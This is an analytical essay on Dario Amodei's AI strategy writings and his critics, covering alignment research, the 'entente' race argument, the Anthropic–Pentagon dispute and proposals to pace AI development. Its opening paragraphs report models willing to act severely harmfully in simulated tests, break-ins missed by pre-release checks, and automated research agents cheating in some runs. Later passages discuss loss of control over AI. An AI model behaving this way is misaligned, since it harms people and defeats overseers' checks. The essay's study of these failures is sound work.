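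It is hard to say whether Claude met the "almost never" goal. Serious incidents were rare, but that may be because models seldom faced situations that could lead to one. When Anthropic re-created such a situation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a big improvement, but 30% is still far from "almost never". Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in a simulation than in the real world.

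Research from August partly answers Habryka's question about where progress on alignment would come from by suggesting that AI might do much of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of Claude agents to work on ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising a model's honest answers from 40% to 91% would close 85% of the gap.

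Anthropic reported in its summary of the study that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, but each researcher had up to eight hours to come up with an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is some evidence against Shapira's claim that alignment can't keep up, because it suggests that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one.

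But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues left out problems where people can't reliably judge whether a fix has worked, which are the problems an AI smarter than its overseers would pose. Their monitor also caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs. Nobody tested whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The break-ins show why it matters that the faults were already measurable. Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal misalignment that severe, because the company had never run a security test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was a simulation. It has since added one. Agents that improve a model's scores on existing tests would have had no reason to look for the problem either. Learning from failures by adding tests afterward can work as long as people can recover from the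 failures, but recovery would be much harder with millions of copies of an AI smarter than the people checking it.

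## Who would hold power, and whose interests the essay serves

Even if AI reliably followed instructions, someone would have to decide who gives them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its plan to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better to stop competing and take the benefits too. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

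For the essay's "entente" strategy to work, democracies have to get ahead in AI, their rivals have to accept a share of its benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition, the coalition has to control its own AI, and its members have to stay democratic.

### Getting ahead and making the offer

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies can get ahead because chips and chipmaking tools are the biggest bottleneck to powerful AI, and China is several years behind the US in producing advanced chips in large numbers. He expects those years to be the critical ones. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever leads when that process takes off may be hard to catch.

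This fits poorly with Amodei's earlier view that the limiting factors would weaken that process. If they do, a lead of a few years would be worth less, and the coalition would have to defend it for longer.

Critics have said more about the offer to rivals. Belfield, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that instead of giving up, other states could seek an agreement or respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and blockades. He caricatured the plan as telling China's Communist Party about a long-term strategy of "containment, regime change and hegemony" and asking it not to interfere. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, agreed and called such talk "warmongering rhetoric".

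Amodei's later writing gives rivals more to worry about. He isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI, which might find ways to locate and strike missile submarines. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before it does, and an offer of better medicine may not tempt rulers who expect to lose power. That offer seems more likely to win over neutral countries than the governments Amodei fears most.

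### An arms race or a suicide race

Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the coalition would lose control of its own AI. He thinks people are closer to building AI that matches humans at nearly every mental task than to knowing how to control it. He expects China to respond to the entente strategy by racing too, and both sides to cut corners on safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either finishes.

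Invented numbers can show what his argument depends on. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a country, losing to a rival that controls its own AI is worth −10, and uncontrolled AI is worth −100 to each side. If both hold back, each gets 0.

If the rival holds back and the country is sure to finish first by racing, racing is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the country controls its AI. That is better than 0 only if *p* exceeds about 91%. Critch puts the chance that people solve the control problem at 75%, which would make racing worth −17.5.

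The answer changes if the rival would certainly finish anyway. Holding back then has an expected value of −10*q* − 100(1 − *q*), where *q* is the rival's chance of controlling its AI. Racing is better whenever *p* is more than about 82% of *q*. If both sides would have the same chance of control without a race, racing is better unless haste cuts that chance by more than about 18%, for example from 75% to below 61%.

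| If the rival | Other assumptions | Racing pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Racing guarantees finishing first | The chance of control is above 91% |
| Finishes anyway | Racing guarantees finishing first | Haste cuts the chance of control by less than 18% |
| Finishes anyway | Racing gives an even chance of finishing first | Haste cuts it by less than 10% |
| Finishes anyway | Racing guarantees finishing first, and losing costs 50 | Haste cuts it by less than 55% |

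So Tegmark and Amodei can agree that uncontrolled AI would be a disaster and still disagree about racing, because they differ on whether rivals would hold back and how much haste harms safety. They may also differ on how bad losing would be. A commenter on Tegmark's post suspected that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than AI takeover unless someone acts to prevent it. Amodei writes that AI could make a "global totalitarian dictatorship" possible, and the table's last row shows how much more risk a country might accept to avoid that.

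Tegmark proposes that countries instead build "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Before putting more general AI on the market, developers would have to show with numbers that it is safe enough, as jet engine makers do with failure rates. The standards would also restrict the development of potentially uncontrollable systems. Tegmark expects the US and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

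In the example, self-interest is enough to prevent a race if each side trusts the other to hold back and the chance of control is below 91%. If each expects the other to finish, both may race even though both would prefer to stop. Another commenter similarly said that the winning move is "agreement" rather than refusing to play, and added that treaties on nuclear weapons and climate had gone badly. Tegmark's plan therefore needs some way for each country to check what the other is building.

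Tegmark thinks tool AI can deliver almost everything people now want from AI, and that the rest is worth waiting another couple of decades for. But Amodei's medical forecast depends on AI that can run whole research programs by itself. If Amodei is right about how fast such AI could find cures, some patients would die waiting for it.

### Would the coalition stay democratic?

Amodei also hopes that AI will help democracy spread by giving people better information. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, authoritarian governments survive through deception, so the truth will favor democracy, and democracies will control the AI and make sure it promotes the truth. Mowshowitz is "highly suspicious" of this. One reason to share his suspicion is that a government that could decide what AI presents as true would also have an excellent propaganda tool.

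Greer objects that liberal democracy can't win free and fair elections in many countries, which together contain most of the world's population. Amodei could reply that propaganda has misled those voters, but he would need evidence that they would choose differently without it, since people can know the facts and still want a different kind of government.

Amodei also worries about the coalition's own members. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power and puts democracies with advanced AI second, behind only the Chinese Communist Party. Repressive governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. A drone army might need only a handful of operators, so Amodei fears there would be too few "fingers on the button". He wants to ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he thinks existing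 law may not be enough. For instance, it might be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in public places and use AI to work out who is disloyal.

Amodei puts AI companies fourth on his list, after undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. They have the datacenters, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with many millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash through their products. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance is enough and suggests that companies publicly promise not to, for example, stockpile weapons or let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. A public promise would make violations easier to condemn, but someone outside the company would still have to discover them.

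### Anthropic against the government

A month after Amodei published that list, Anthropic and the US government were fighting over who could set limits on AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that the company supported all lawful national security uses of Claude except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that this surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models aren't reliable enough for these weapons. After months of negotiations failed, Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that the company says no American firm had publicly received before.

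Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about parallel versions of the supply chain risk label. In August, a California judge called one "illegal and baseless" and found it was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

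In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

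Both sides have a reasonable fear. Anthropic was trying to prevent two of the abuses that Amodei thinks could end a democracy. But nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can limit how an army uses the company's AI has a kind of power that Amodei wants people to watch. Anthropic has said that military decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned only broad categories of use. That resolves part of the worry, but a private company still chooses the categories unless a legislature does.

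In June, the government used a different power, export control. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an order required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using those two models, and the company disabled them for all customers. An October article in Lawfare says that access returned on July 1. Customers in allied democracies had lost access too. Amodei's coalition depends on offering other countries the benefits of AI, and a government deciding whether to join would now have to consider that the United States might cut off its access.

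### Slowing down, and "regulatory capture"

Amodei's 2024 plan called for "scaling quickly", but in the fall of 2026 he asked the industry to slow down. His September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the US coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. In January he had said he was skeptical of most international cooperation on AI.

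In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside AI companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases.

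Amodei still rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He now gives more weight to the harm done by moving too fast, but still expects rivals to keep developing AI if democracies stop.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. But Amodei is proposing rules for frontier AI, the most capable systems, and Sacks's objection would be much weaker if Congress exempted everything below that level.

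A mandatory wait could also help or hurt Anthropic. It would slow the company's own research, but if every company had to wait equally long, the leader would keep its lead. Support from competitors doesn't resolve this question, because large companies could all benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. Their employees had already asked the government for ways to slow AI if necessary, in a July letter from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that Stan (2026) describes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

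Some critics think Amodei wants too little government involvement. Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He complained that the proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which already does much of what Amodei wants to require of others. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government can punish them. Evaluators without that backing reminded him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. He also expected poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the company they were checking.

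Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The November proposals partly meet this objection, since Amodei now wants the rules "in law", but who would write that law is still an open question. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's leaders made their own call for shared limits on the same day. AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first call.

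### Three charges of self-interest

Amodei's critics often treat his financial interest as evidence against his claims. Such a motive is a good reason to check claims carefully, especially when readers have to take the speaker's word for something or can't tell what the speaker has left out. It matters much less for arguments that readers can check for themselves.

Torres and others say *Machines of Loving Grace* is marketing. Amodei anticipated this when he wrote that it's bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting whatever you have a stake in. Acknowledging his conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and the essay does make his company's product sound extremely valuable. But whether his medical forecast is right depends only on facts about biology, trials and AI, and a critic with no stake would have to examine the same facts.

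In October 2024, a LessWrong commenter accused Amodei of selective disclosure. The commenter reported that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's own. Anthropic instead wrote of "catastrophic" risks, a term that can also describe far smaller disasters. The commenter found it suspicious that Amodei would publish such a long account of AI's benefits without an equally thorough one of the threat to human survival.

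Other people's replies show that Amodei hadn't hidden his views on existential risk. In written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, he treated it as a serious possibility, and that year he signed a public statement calling for work to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The Anthropic employee who discussed the essay on LessWrong believed that everything in it honestly reflected Amodei's views. The commenter answered that the complaint was about Anthropic's writing as a whole. That was fair in 2024, because few customers read Senate testimony. The complaint became much weaker in January 2026, when Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses at length how AI might destroy humanity.

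The last criticism is that the entente strategy gives an AI company a patriotic excuse to race. Tegmark raised this only in passing, noting that tobacco and oil companies have also made creative arguments against regulation. Amodei's later calls for regulation weaken that comparison, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Its refusal to drop the two exceptions for the Pentagon is a public example. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public" as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. That is evidence about how much Amodei would sacrifice to slow down, but not about whether China would keep racing if American companies stopped.
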